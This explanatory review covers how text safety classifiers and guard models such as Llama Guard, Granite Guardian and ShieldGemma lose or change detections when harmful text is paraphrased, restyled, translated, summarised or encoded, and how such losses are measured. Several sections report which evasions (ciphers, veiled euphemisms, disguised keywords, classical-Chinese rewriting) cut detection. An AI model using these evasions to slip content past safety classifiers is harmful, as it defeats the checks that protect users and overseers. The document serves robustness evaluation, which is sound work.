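# How text safety classifiers hold up when harmful content is paraphrased or restyled

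## What do text safety classifiers detect, and what is a style transform?

A text safety classifier is a system that outputs a score or verdict on whether a text is harmful, deceptive or part of an attack. Companies that run chatbots place these classifiers around their language models, and social media platforms run them over posts. As evidence that a classifier works, developers usually cite its baseline score, which is its measured performance on a fixed set of test texts. But people can write the same harmful request or false story in slang, in bureaucratic language, in Turkish or in three sentences instead of thirty, and a classifier that flags one version will not necessarily flag the others. Researchers study this with transforms, which are rewritings intended to keep a text's content but change its form. How much a transform affects detection depends on the classifier, the transform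 and what the developers wanted the classifier to detect.

### Where classifiers sit

*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) traces the field back to classifiers trained on social-media data, such as Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Classifiers are still used on posts, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and fake reviews on a review site. But *Opir* also cites the 2023 benchmark ToxicChat, which found that classifiers trained on social-media text did substantially worse on real conversations with a chatbot, where people give instructions and role-play.

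Classifiers can be placed at several points around a chatbot. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model past its safety training), sorts defences by whether they act before the model reads the prompt, during its computation, or after it has answered. A classifier on prompts can stop a request before the model starts processing it, while a classifier on outputs acts later but can check what the model actually produced. Anthropic now combines the two in an "exchange classifier", which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes as judging the answer together with the prompt while the answer is still being written, because some answers look harmless unless you know the question.

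The newest place to put a classifier is in front of an agent's actions. An agent is a language model that can call tools, for instance to send an email or move money. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, study guards that check every tool call before it runs. Such a guard takes in the user's request, the record of the task so far and the proposed call. It judges the call and uses the request only as context, so rewording the request should not change the verdict.

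### From text to score

The simplest classifiers count words. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns a text into a long list of numbers, one for each term in a vocabulary. In the textbook form, term $t$ gets the weight $x_t = \mathrm{tf}_t \cdot \log(N/\mathrm{df}_t)$: the number of times it occurs in the text, scaled up if few of the $N$ training documents contain it. Logistic regression then learns one coefficient per term and computes a score between 0 and 1:

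$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_t w_t x_t\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) build their classifier's vocabulary from single words and adjacent word pairs. They keep only terms that occur in at least two training documents and no more than 95% of them. Terms outside that vocabulary, such as synonyms absent from the training data, contribute nothing to the score. The method is old but still a standard baseline, and *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) uses it as its primary one.

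A fine-tuned encoder is a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and is then trained further on examples labelled safe or unsafe. It represents each word fragment (token) as a vector that depends on the surrounding words, and a small output layer turns those vectors into a score. Shire and Kim fine-tune two common encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, for two and three passes over their data. Encoders are small and fast. The smallest of Stepanov and Smechov's 2026 Opir models typically returns a score in under 10 milliseconds. The Opir models also take the candidate labels as input alongside the text, so one model can score many categories of harm.

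Guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned to label prompts, responses or agent actions as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard established the approach in 2023 and reached its fourth version in 2025. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a typical recent design. The model receives a safety policy, a list of categories and the conversation, then writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" with a category. A second variant scores the answer token by token as it streams in. Training sets have grown from 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard to 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model, according to *TRACE* (2026). Other current guards include Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety, one of fifteen that *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which checks model outputs and has only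 0.8 billion parameters.

Unlike most of these classifiers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reaches a verdict by reasoning from a written policy that the developer supplies at the time of use. OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer the rule from similarities among examples that annotators labelled unsafe. Reasoning from the policy might make the model depend less on surface wording, but OpenAI does not test this in its post. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

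An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to judge whether a text is harmful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) append the text to a fixed prompt and parse the reply into a verdict without a score. They tried eight other prompts and saw no significant improvement. Demirkiran and Ernstberger instead ask for three separate ratings, combine them into one number and block the action if that number is 0.5 or above.

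Probes do without a second language model. While a language model processes a text, it represents every token at every layer as a list of numbers, its activations. The basic linear probe of Kramár and colleagues takes the activations $\mathbf{x}_j$ at one middle layer, multiplies each by a learned vector $\mathbf{w}$, and averages over the $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j.$$

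The same function $\sigma$ as above, after a constant shift, converts $f$ into a score. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation, and Google has put probes for cyber misuse into the public versions of Gemini. Both Google DeepMind and Anthropic also chain classifiers together. In the cascade of Kramár and colleagues, the probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones go to an LLM judge. Sending 8% of texts to the judge gave a lower error than using either the probe or the judge alone, though with wide error bars. Cascades complicate measuring robustness because a rewrite that lowers the probe's score far enough never reaches the judge, so testing only the judge would miss the failure.

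### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The system flags a text when its score is above a set value, called the threshold. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags 90 of the harmful texts and 20 of the harmless ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful texts it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless texts it flags, is 2%. At a threshold of 0.8, it might flag 75 harmful texts and 5 harmless ones, for a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 0.5%.

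Many benchmarks combine these counts into a single score, F1, which is twice the number of correctly flagged texts divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. In the example, F1 is 0.86 at the lower threshold and 0.83 at the higher one. The scores are close even though the higher threshold misses 25 harmful texts and the lower one misses 10.

If someone now rewrites the 100 harmful texts and the classifier flags only 40 of them at the threshold of 0.5, the TPR drops from 90% to 40%. The FPR stays at 2% because the harmless texts haven't changed. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the lost TPR but cause more false alarms. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, note that most real traffic is harmless, so even a modest FPR can make a safeguard unusable. To limit false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues set the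 threshold of their exchange classifier so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

The best threshold can also vary between training runs of the same model. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa-v3 classifier five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a text that scores 0.6 could be flagged by one version of the model and not by another. A threshold chosen for one kind of text also may not work for another. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a probe's threshold, set using broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests that concerned the same topics as harmful ones.

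Guard models that output only a word have no adjustable threshold unless the operator can access the probabilities behind that word. Qwen3Guard has a crude substitute in its middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Switching the same 4-billion-parameter model from strict to loose raises its F1 on ToxicChat from 69.5 to 82.8 (on a scale of 100) but lowers it on Aegis, another benchmark of prompts, from 90.8 to 76.3. The benchmarks define "harmful" differently, so any baseline score partly reflects how closely the classifier matches the benchmark's definition.

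### Harmful subject matter, attack-like form and the writing itself

Text safety classifiers differ in what they look for. Some look for harmful subject matter, such as violence, self-harm or stolen personal data. Attack detectors look for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a prompt, web page or document to take control of a model. Other classifiers look for a property of the writing, such as a sensational tone or machine authorship.

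Harmful content and attacks on AI systems are different things, though a text can be both. A polite question about how to build a bomb has a harmful subject but is not an attack. A sentence on a web page that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's inbox is an attack, even though it uses the ordinary words of office email. Akinrele and Gowda, drawing on earlier work, describe prompt injection as confusion over which text has the authority to give instructions, which makes it more than a problem of harmful text. Developers increasingly separate harmful content from attacks when they design classifiers. Qwen3Guard has eight categories of harm plus a "jailbreak" label that applies only to inputs, and *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) leaves injections and jailbreaks to dedicated models.

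A style transform affects each detection target differently. For harmful subject matter, the correct label is fairly clear. Bomb-making instructions are still bomb-making instructions in formal English, so if the rewrite keeps the content, the label should stay the same, and a classifier that misses the rewrite has made an error.

With attacks, the form is part of what makes the text dangerous. If someone rewrites a planted instruction as a neutral report that somebody gave an instruction, there may be no attack left to detect, in which case the classifier is right to let it pass. To tell whether a miss is a failure, we need to know whether the rewritten attack still works on the model behind the classifier, but studies of detectors often leave this out. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful when it passes the detector, and say they do not measure whether the model would then obey it.

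When a classifier detects a property of the writing itself, a style transform can change the property being tested. In Shire and Kim's data, for example, every harmless text in the training and test splits is a paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and keeps the label of the original. That is reasonable for an attack detector, since a harmless recipe request stays harmless when paraphrased. For a detector of machine-written text, the same paraphrasing would turn every human-written original into a positive example. Sensational news is harder to judge. A false story rewritten in a sober tone is no longer sensational, but it is still false. Whether a detector that passes it has failed depends on whether its developers offered it as a detector of tone or of falsehood, and a classifier that has only the text of the story cannot check it against events.

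### The kinds of transform

The table orders transforms roughly by how much of the visible text they change.

| Transform | What changes | What happens to the content |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and formatting | A few characters, spacing, layout | Kept by design |
| Paraphrase | Wording and sentence structure; tone and register stay | Kept by design, with small shifts of meaning possible |
| Style change | Register or tone, for example casual to formal | Kept by design, though emphasis and implied attitude may go |
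| Summary | Length and level of detail | Some lost by design |
| Change of genre | The kind of text, for example a report turned into a dialogue | Some may be lost, and some added |
| Translation | Nearly every word | Kept by design; nuance may go |
| Encoding | Nearly every character | Kept exactly, for a reader able to decode it |

The order is a poor guide to how much content a transform loses. Encoding makes a text unrecognisable at a glance but loses none of its content, whereas a summary can read much like the original and omit its essential paragraph. A change of genre is a drastic style change, but it has its own row because turning a report into a dialogue requires adding speakers and a setting.

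Published studies do not use these names consistently. Demirkiran and Ernstberger count six kinds of English rewording as paraphrase: keyboard typos in 8% of eligible words, one human paraphrase, and four language-model rewrites labelled lexical, terse, verbose-polite and casual. By the table's definitions, the verbose-polite and casual rewrites are style changes, and the terse one is closer to a summary. Shire and Kim's "obfuscated" attacks swap or insert individual characters without changing the wording, so they fall between typos and full encoding. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that rewriting modern Chinese into classical Chinese was one of the disguises that got past a commercial guardrail between April and June 2026. That rewriting is a style change but also close to a translation.

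A style transform is meant to preserve meaning, but somebody has to check that it does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger required their translations to preserve names, dates and amounts exactly and to add no urgency or permission. Two language models then compared each rewrite with its original. Human readers checked all 580 rewrites in the main set, rejected none and repaired one. They also checked the 116 Swahili and Amharic translations by translating them back, and repaired four. These results are reassuring, but the texts were task instructions in which most of the important details were fixed. Rewriting a long harmful text can change its meaning in many more ways, and if a summary leaves out the harmful part, a classifier is correct to label it safe.

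## How is a loss of detection measured?

Researchers measure a loss of detection by running a classifier on harmful texts and on rewrites of those texts, then comparing how many it flags in each set. If it flags fewer rewrites, a sound experiment has to rule out explanations other than a weakness in the classifier. The rewrites may no longer be harmful, the classifier may give different results when run twice on the same text, or the threshold may have been poorly chosen.

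### Pairing each rewrite with its original

In a paired design, researchers compare each rewrite with its original. Demirkiran and Ernstberger use this design in LinguaGuardBench, their benchmark for agent guards, which contains 1,220 tool calls. Only the wording of the user's request differs between versions. The tool calls, task record and labels are byte-identical, so a changed verdict can't come from a changed label. Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect, because differences in difficulty between texts cancel out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in how models behave, cites earlier work in which pairing made an analysis several times more powerful.

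Language models write most of the rewrites, but they refuse some requests. Even when *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to remove the toxicity from toxic comments, the model refused some of them, and a second, more detailed prompt did not resolve every case. The refused texts are probably among the most blatant, which classifiers detect most easily. If their originals stay in the baseline while their rewrites are missing, the TPR appears to drop even if rewriting has no effect on detection. Computing the baseline only on completed pairs avoids this, but the result then applies only to texts that the model rewrote.

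### Checking that the harm survived

Many studies use an LLM judge to check that a rewrite means the same as its original. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a study of guard models, used the small language model Qwen 1.5 4B both to write paraphrases and to filter them. The paper tested this judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the judge accepted as equivalent, people had rated 64% as very similar, and it accepted 57% of all the very similar pairs. When only verdicts with at least 98% confidence counted, 92% of the accepted pairs were very similar, but the judge accepted only 6.5% of all the very similar pairs. The filter probably does better on real paraphrases, since only about a quarter of the test pairs were very similar. Still, some of the flips in the guard models' verdicts may come from rewrites that changed the meaning.

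Even a perfect similarity check can pass a rewrite that is no longer harmful, because the rewrite may keep nearly everything in the text except the one detail that made it harmful. It is safer to have people label the rewrites for harm without seeing the originals. This matters for plain paraphrases too, because a safety-trained model might soften a text when asked only to reword it. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) examines this possibility.

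Summaries are the hardest case because they can omit the harmful detail. Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 100 harmful documents but only 45 of their summaries, an apparent loss of 45 percentage points. Reviewers then find that 40 summaries omit the harmful detail and that all 45 flagged summaries are among the other 60. The 40 no longer count as misses, so the TPR on summaries is 45 out of 60, or 75%. If the classifier flagged 54 of the 60 corresponding originals, or 90%, the real loss is 15 points.

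Summaries also change tone. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI browsers toned down the anger in 56.1% of news articles that expressed any, and added anger to only 2.3% of the others. These were ordinary news articles, but summaries of harmful texts may well be calmer too, which could lower a classifier's score even where the harmful detail survives.

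### Fixing the threshold in advance

Researchers should set the threshold before they look at the rewrites, using harmless calibration texts that are not part of the test. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) sorts the scores of $m$ calibration texts from low to high and flags any text that scores above the $(m-k)$-th, where $k = \lfloor \alpha m \rfloor$ and $\alpha$ is the target false positive rate. With 1,000 calibration texts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, and at most ten calibration texts score above it.

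The FPR on new texts can still miss the target, so the same paper reports the achieved FPR next to each change in TPR. The gap was large in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which studied guardrails that compare texts written by AI agents. Its thresholds produced no alerts on 192 harmless calibration texts, but on 192 new harmless texts with different templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because an FPR above about 1.6% would have been improbable if the new texts had resembled the calibration texts and each had been independent.

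Conformal prediction is a way of setting thresholds with a mathematical guarantee. For a new text with score $s$ and calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ from harmless texts, it computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{m+1},$$

which is roughly the share of harmless texts that look at least as suspicious. The system flags the text if $p \le \alpha$, and the FPR is then at most $\alpha$ on average. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested this on phishing emails with a target of 1%. Other calibration methods missed the target by about 1.2 points on average and overshot it by 3.0 points in the worst case, while the conformal threshold stayed within it. For a company that receives 49,500 harmless emails a day, an overshoot of 3.0 points means about 1,980 false alarms instead of 495.

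The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration texts and the new text would not change their joint probability distribution, so nothing systematic sets the new text apart. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that the usual guarantee applies if the same model rewords both the calibration texts and the test texts, because the two sets still match. If the model rewords only the test texts, the guarantee needs further conditions. Experiments on rewriting deliberately create this mismatch, because a deployed classifier keeps its threshold when users change their wording.

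### Harmless rewrites and placebo edits

Tests should also apply the same transforms to harmless texts. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful texts both before and after they are rewritten in legal English, but the same rewriting raises its false positive rate from 2% to 40%. The classifier may be flagging legal English itself, so the steady 90% isn't enough to show that it is robust. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduced ParaGuard, a collection that suits this kind of test. It starts from 2,000 harmless prompts and adds up to five reworded variants of each, for about 10,000 in total.

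Some verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the rewording. To measure how many, Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a placebo edit that adds a space at the end of the request and reduces double spaces to single ones. They also ran each guard that they accessed through a hosted service three times. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo, and the same percentage when the request was made polite and wordy. The polite rewording therefore had no measurable effect on how often verdicts changed, but without the placebo a reader would have attributed those changes to politeness.

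Changing the spacing of a text doesn't show the effect of having a language model rewrite all of it, since the model may add its own habits of wording. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses a stricter control, in which Anthropic's Sonnet model paraphrases each online comment twice, with instructions that differ in one sentence. One paraphrase keeps the word "you", and the other refers to the same person in the third person. Because the same model writes both, its rewriting alone can't explain a consistent difference in verdicts. Researchers could test a style change the same way, by comparing the restyled text with a plain paraphrase from the same model instead of with the original.

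An LLM judge that can give different answers to the same input needs to be run repeatedly. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) collect many outputs for the original input and many for the altered one, then test whether the two sets differ by more than random variation would produce.

### Confidence intervals

Ten rewrites of one text provide less evidence than single rewrites of ten texts, because a classifier that misses one rewrite is likely to miss others from the same source. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that the usual error formulas break down when test questions come in related groups like this. A textbook approximation gives an idea of the size of the problem. If $n$ rewrites come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective number of independent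 rewrites is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For 1,000 rewrites of 100 texts, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for rewrites of the same text, the effective sample size is about 182. A measured true positive rate of 50% then has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 if the rewrites were independent.

Researchers often use a clustered bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the loss of detection. They draw source texts at random with replacement, include all the rewrites of each text they draw, and compute the loss again. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* repeats this 2,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The paper keeps its thresholds fixed, so its intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing a threshold on a limited calibration set.

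The clusters also have to match what the researchers changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger cluster by the 589 task records in their benchmark, but they rewrote only 58 different user requests, and they acknowledge that their intervals are probably too narrow.

A wide interval that includes zero is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence bounds for this problem. To apply them to classifiers, researchers would decide in advance that, say, a loss of less than 2 points is negligible, and claim robustness only if the whole interval lies within that bound.

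### What the metrics count

| Metric | Definition | Uses a threshold? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in TPR | TPR on rewrites minus TPR on originals | Yes | Flips in opposite directions cancel |
| Flip rate per rewrite | Share of rewrites whose verdict differs from the original's | Yes | Counts improvements and errors alike |
| Flip rate per set | Share of originals with at least one flipped rewrite | Yes | Grows with the number of rewrites |
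| Placebo-adjusted flip rate | Flip rate minus the flip rate under a placebo edit | Yes | Depends on how good the placebo is |
| AUROC | Chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one | No | Can stay high while the deployed system misses most attacks |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | No | Does not measure detection |

The change in TPR comes closest to showing what an operator wants to know, which is how many more harmful texts get through. Reports should give it in percentage points together with the baseline. If a collapse means losing more than half the baseline TPR, a 40-point drop from 90% to 50% is serious but just short of a collapse, while a 25-point drop from 40% to 15% is a collapse.

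Flip rates measure consistency. If $a$ is the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags only in the original version and $b$ the share it flags only after rewriting, then

$$\Delta \text{TPR} = b - a, \qquad \text{flip rate} = a + b.$$

If $a$, the share of harmful texts detected only before the rewrite, is 6% and $b$, the share detected only after it, is 5%, the TPR falls by only one point while the flip rate is 11%. Many flip rates are also calculated over harmful and harmless texts together, and some of the flips are corrections. For example, the agent guard ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the requests into Swahili, but its FPR fell by 5.3 points.

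Pinneri and Louizos count per set: an original counts as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different verdict. If each rewrite flips with probability $q$, independently of the others, a set of $n$ rewrites contains at least one flip with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If each rewrite independently has a 7% chance of flipping the verdict, the chance that at least one rewrite in a set flips it is 30% for a set of five, 52% for ten and 73% for eighteen. This per-set rate rises because larger sets give the classifier more chances to flip, not because it is less consistent. Real rewrites are not independent, which makes the inflation smaller. If 7% of the originals flip under every rewrite and the rest never flip, the per-rewrite and per-set rates are both 7%. Readers can't calculate the per-rewrite rate from the per-set rate without knowing how the flips cluster. The per-set rate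 is still useful because it measures how often someone with that many attempts would find a wording that changes the verdict.

Pinneri and Louizos make another choice that raises their headline figures. They sort the original texts into three groups by the guard's score (confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe) and compute a flip rate for each. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the rates are 50%, 83.3% and 0.25%. The "average" flip rate of 44.5% is the plain mean of these three, so each group counts equally, however many texts it contains. If most of the texts were confidently safe, the share of all originals with a flip would be far below 44.5%.

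AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. A value of 1 means that every harmful text scores above every harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the harmless texts score between 0.1 and 0.3, and rewriting lowers all harmful scores from 0.9 to 0.4. The AUROC stays at 1, but the TPR at a threshold of 0.5 drops from 100% to zero. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore reports both AUROC and the rates at a frozen threshold when it tests whether probes still work after an update to the model they read. The paper counts a probe as damaged if its false positives at least double or fall to half or less. A high AUROC with a low TPR suggests that a new threshold could help, provided the operator has reworded examples to set it with.

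ECE measures whether a classifier's scores work as probabilities. Researchers group the texts into bins by score and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\big|,$$

where $|B_j|$ is the number of texts in bin $j$, $n$ is the total number of texts, acc is the share of correct verdicts and conf is the average confidence. If a classifier is 90% confident about a group of texts and right about 70% of them, that bin has a gap of 0.2. ECE and robustness can come apart completely. Temperature scaling, a standard way of lowering ECE, divides each score's log-odds by a constant $T$. When $T$ is above 1, this moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it, so at a threshold of 0.5 not one verdict changes. Yet Pinneri and Louizos report that the flip rate in the ambiguous group fell from 50% to 3% for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model. As their own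 appendix explains, the scaling moves texts from one group to another. Texts with stable verdicts probably joined the ambiguous group and diluted its flip rate.

### An audit that calibrates on paraphrases

The choice of calibration texts can matter as much as the choice of metric. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, listed for ICML 2026) tested Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the five classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases.

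Punjabi treats the verdict as a permutation test. The standard form of such a test scores and ranks a harmless prompt together with 19 harmless paraphrases of it. If the 20 texts are exchangeable, the original is equally likely to have any rank, so it has the highest score one time in 20. Flagging a prompt only when it has the highest score would therefore give a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% for any classifier. Punjabi uses the same idea to set a separate threshold for each prompt. After this calibration, the FPR on harmless content was 11–23%, and detection on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

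For four of the five classifiers, calibrated detection was only 10–14%, no better than their false alarm rate on the anchors, so a flag at those thresholds would hardly help to separate a harmful request from an anchor. But the anchors came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, which collect harmless prompts that look harmful. The default rejection rates of 5–92% therefore do not estimate the FPR on ordinary traffic, and the loss of detection would probably be smaller if the anchors were ordinary harmless prompts.

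The exchangeability assumption is also in doubt. Punjabi found that the ranks of the harmless prompts among their paraphrases were far from evenly spread, and presents this as a fault in the classifiers. But if the prompts and their paraphrases were exchangeable, the ranks would be evenly spread for any classifier, apart from the effect of tied scores. Unless ties explain the pattern, the original prompts differ systematically from their paraphrases, and the guarantee does not apply. This would happen if the rewriting model consistently made prompts more polite or more explicit.

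Llama Guard 4 kept a detection rate of 42%, which Punjabi takes as a sign that it has learned to ignore paraphrasing. Whether the figure supports that reading depends on which texts set the threshold. If the method ranks a harmful prompt among its own paraphrases, a classifier that gave all of them the same high score would flag almost none, so a low detection rate could result from perfectly consistent scores. A more direct test would compare the share of original and reworded harmful prompts flagged at one fixed threshold.

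## How often do guard models change their verdict when text is reworded, shortened or translated?

Published flip rates for guard models and LLM judges range from almost zero to 91%. The rates are highest in experiments that reword the text a guard judges, and lowest in an experiment that rewords only the user's request and leaves the judged action unchanged. Researchers also count flips in different ways, which explains part of the remaining spread.

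### Rewording the judged text

Pinneri and Louizos had a language model answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech, and then paraphrase each answer several times. Six guard models scored every answer and paraphrase: the smaller and larger sizes of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. An answer counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase got the opposite verdict. Depending on the guard, 36–75% of the answers it first rated confidently unsafe flipped, compared with fewer than 1% of those it first rated confidently safe.

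The table shows these rates beside those from a harder test, in which the rewrites imitate four exaggerated styles, including legalese and pirate talk. It leaves out answers whose first score was ambiguous. For those answers, the rate reached 91% under the style changes.

| Guard model | First rated unsafe: paraphrase | First rated unsafe: style change | First rated safe: paraphrase | First rated safe: style change |
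|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 58.3% | 0.25% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 84.9% | 0.80% | 13.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 20.0% | 0.06% | 18.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 27.3% | 0.77% | 49.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 0.58% | 9.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 54.6% | 0.49% | 11.5% |

The gap in flip rates could arise even if paraphrasing doesn't tend to make harmful text look safe. Suppose a guard rates 20 of 1,000 answers unsafe and 980 safe, and paraphrasing changes ten verdicts in each direction. The flip rate is then 50% for the unsafe group and about 1% for the safe group.

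Pinneri and Louizos do not report the group sizes, but the real groups were probably about this lopsided. A flip rate of 0.06% requires roughly 1,500 safe answers or more, whereas the simplest fraction that gives 35.71%, the unrounded figure for the smaller Granite Guardian, is 5 out of 14. If that guard rated only 14 answers unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for its flip rate runs from about 16% to 61%. The paper also counts flips without human labels, so some flips may correct a false alarm.

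Bad paraphrases may also cause some flips, since the same small model wrote and checked them and its checks were unreliable, but they can't explain all of the instability. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked some paraphrases by hand, including many ways of refusing a request, which are harmless in any wording. The larger Llama Guard 3 gave each refusal an average safety score above 0.95. But the guard also reads the user's prompt, and for most of the wordings, the score differed from that of the original refusal by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt. Such large swings seem to be rare, and they depend on the combination of prompt and answer.

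The style changes had a clearer effect on safe answers than on unsafe ones. Compared with plain paraphrase, they raised the flip rate for safe answers in all six guards, from under 1% to between 6% and 49%. For unsafe answers, the rate rose in four guards and fell in two. So the style changes mostly led guards to flag safe answers as unsafe. Some of these new flags may be justified, because restyling can change the content. In one published example, a formal official sentence about foreign nationals became a blunt nativist remark, and its safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02.

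Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often 15 guard models, including all six above, miss plainly harmful prompts. They used 100 unsafe prompts from SimpleSafetyTests and 100 safe prompts as a control. They then added one typo to each keyword, disguised the keywords in six ways, encoded the whole prompt with three ciphers, or rewrote it by hand as a "veiled expression", which hints at the request through euphemism or metaphor. On average, the models missed 7% of the original unsafe prompts, 17% of those with a mix of typos and 30% of the veiled versions.

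The next table gives the share of prompts flagged by the larger model in each of the same three families. Each cell shows the figure for harmful prompts before the slash and for harmless prompts after it. Ranges cover the different disguises or ciphers.

| Transform | Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | Llama Guard 3, 8B | ShieldGemma, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% / 1% | 99% / 0% | 72% / 0% |
| Mixed typos | 98% / 12% | 92% / 0% | 60% / 0% |
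| Disguised keywords | 97–100% / 0–92% | 78–98% / 0–21% | 45–73% / 0–3% |
| Ciphers | 0–100% / 0–100% | 0–29% / 0–48% | 0% / 0% |
| Veiled expressions | 94% / not tested | 68% / not tested | 51% / not tested |

Typos and disguised keywords barely reduced the share of harmful prompts that Granite Guardian flagged, but for four of the six disguises it also flagged between 18% and 92% of the harmless prompts. It was robust to the other two, flagging 99% of the harmful prompts and no more than 2% of the harmless ones. Its verdicts on ciphers depended even less on content. It flagged 79% of the harmful prompts and 74% of the harmless ones with one cipher, nothing with another, and everything with a third. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the Granite models learned to treat disguised keywords as unsafe in themselves. Pinneri and Louizos's experiment fits this explanation, since the Granite models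 flagged many safe answers written in odd styles.

Llama Guard 3, by contrast, raised few false alarms on misspelled prompts but missed 32% of the veiled ones, compared with 1% of the originals. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on the 32% is about 9 points. Bassani and Sanchez wrote the veiled prompts themselves because automatic methods often changed the meaning, and they did not test whether a chatbot would have answered them. They also wrote no harmless veiled prompts, so Granite Guardian could have reached its 94% by detecting the hinted meaning or by flagging indirect language in general.

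Typos, disguised keywords and veiled expressions didn't cut the TPR of any of the 15 models to less than half its baseline, but ciphers did. One cipher had this effect on 12 models, and the other three models flagged at least 94% of the harmless prompts written in it. These models apparently can't read the encoded text, so they either pass nearly all of it or block nearly all of it.

Commercial moderation services also lose many flags when a language model rewrites the text. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested services from OpenAI and Clarifai and two from Google on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. Translating one sentence of each comment into German and back changed the share of comments that a service flagged by 1.3 to 6.4 percentage points. Rewriting the comments with GPT-3.5 Turbo changed that share by 5.4 to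 31.8 points. These are net changes, so the share of comments whose verdict changed must be at least as high.

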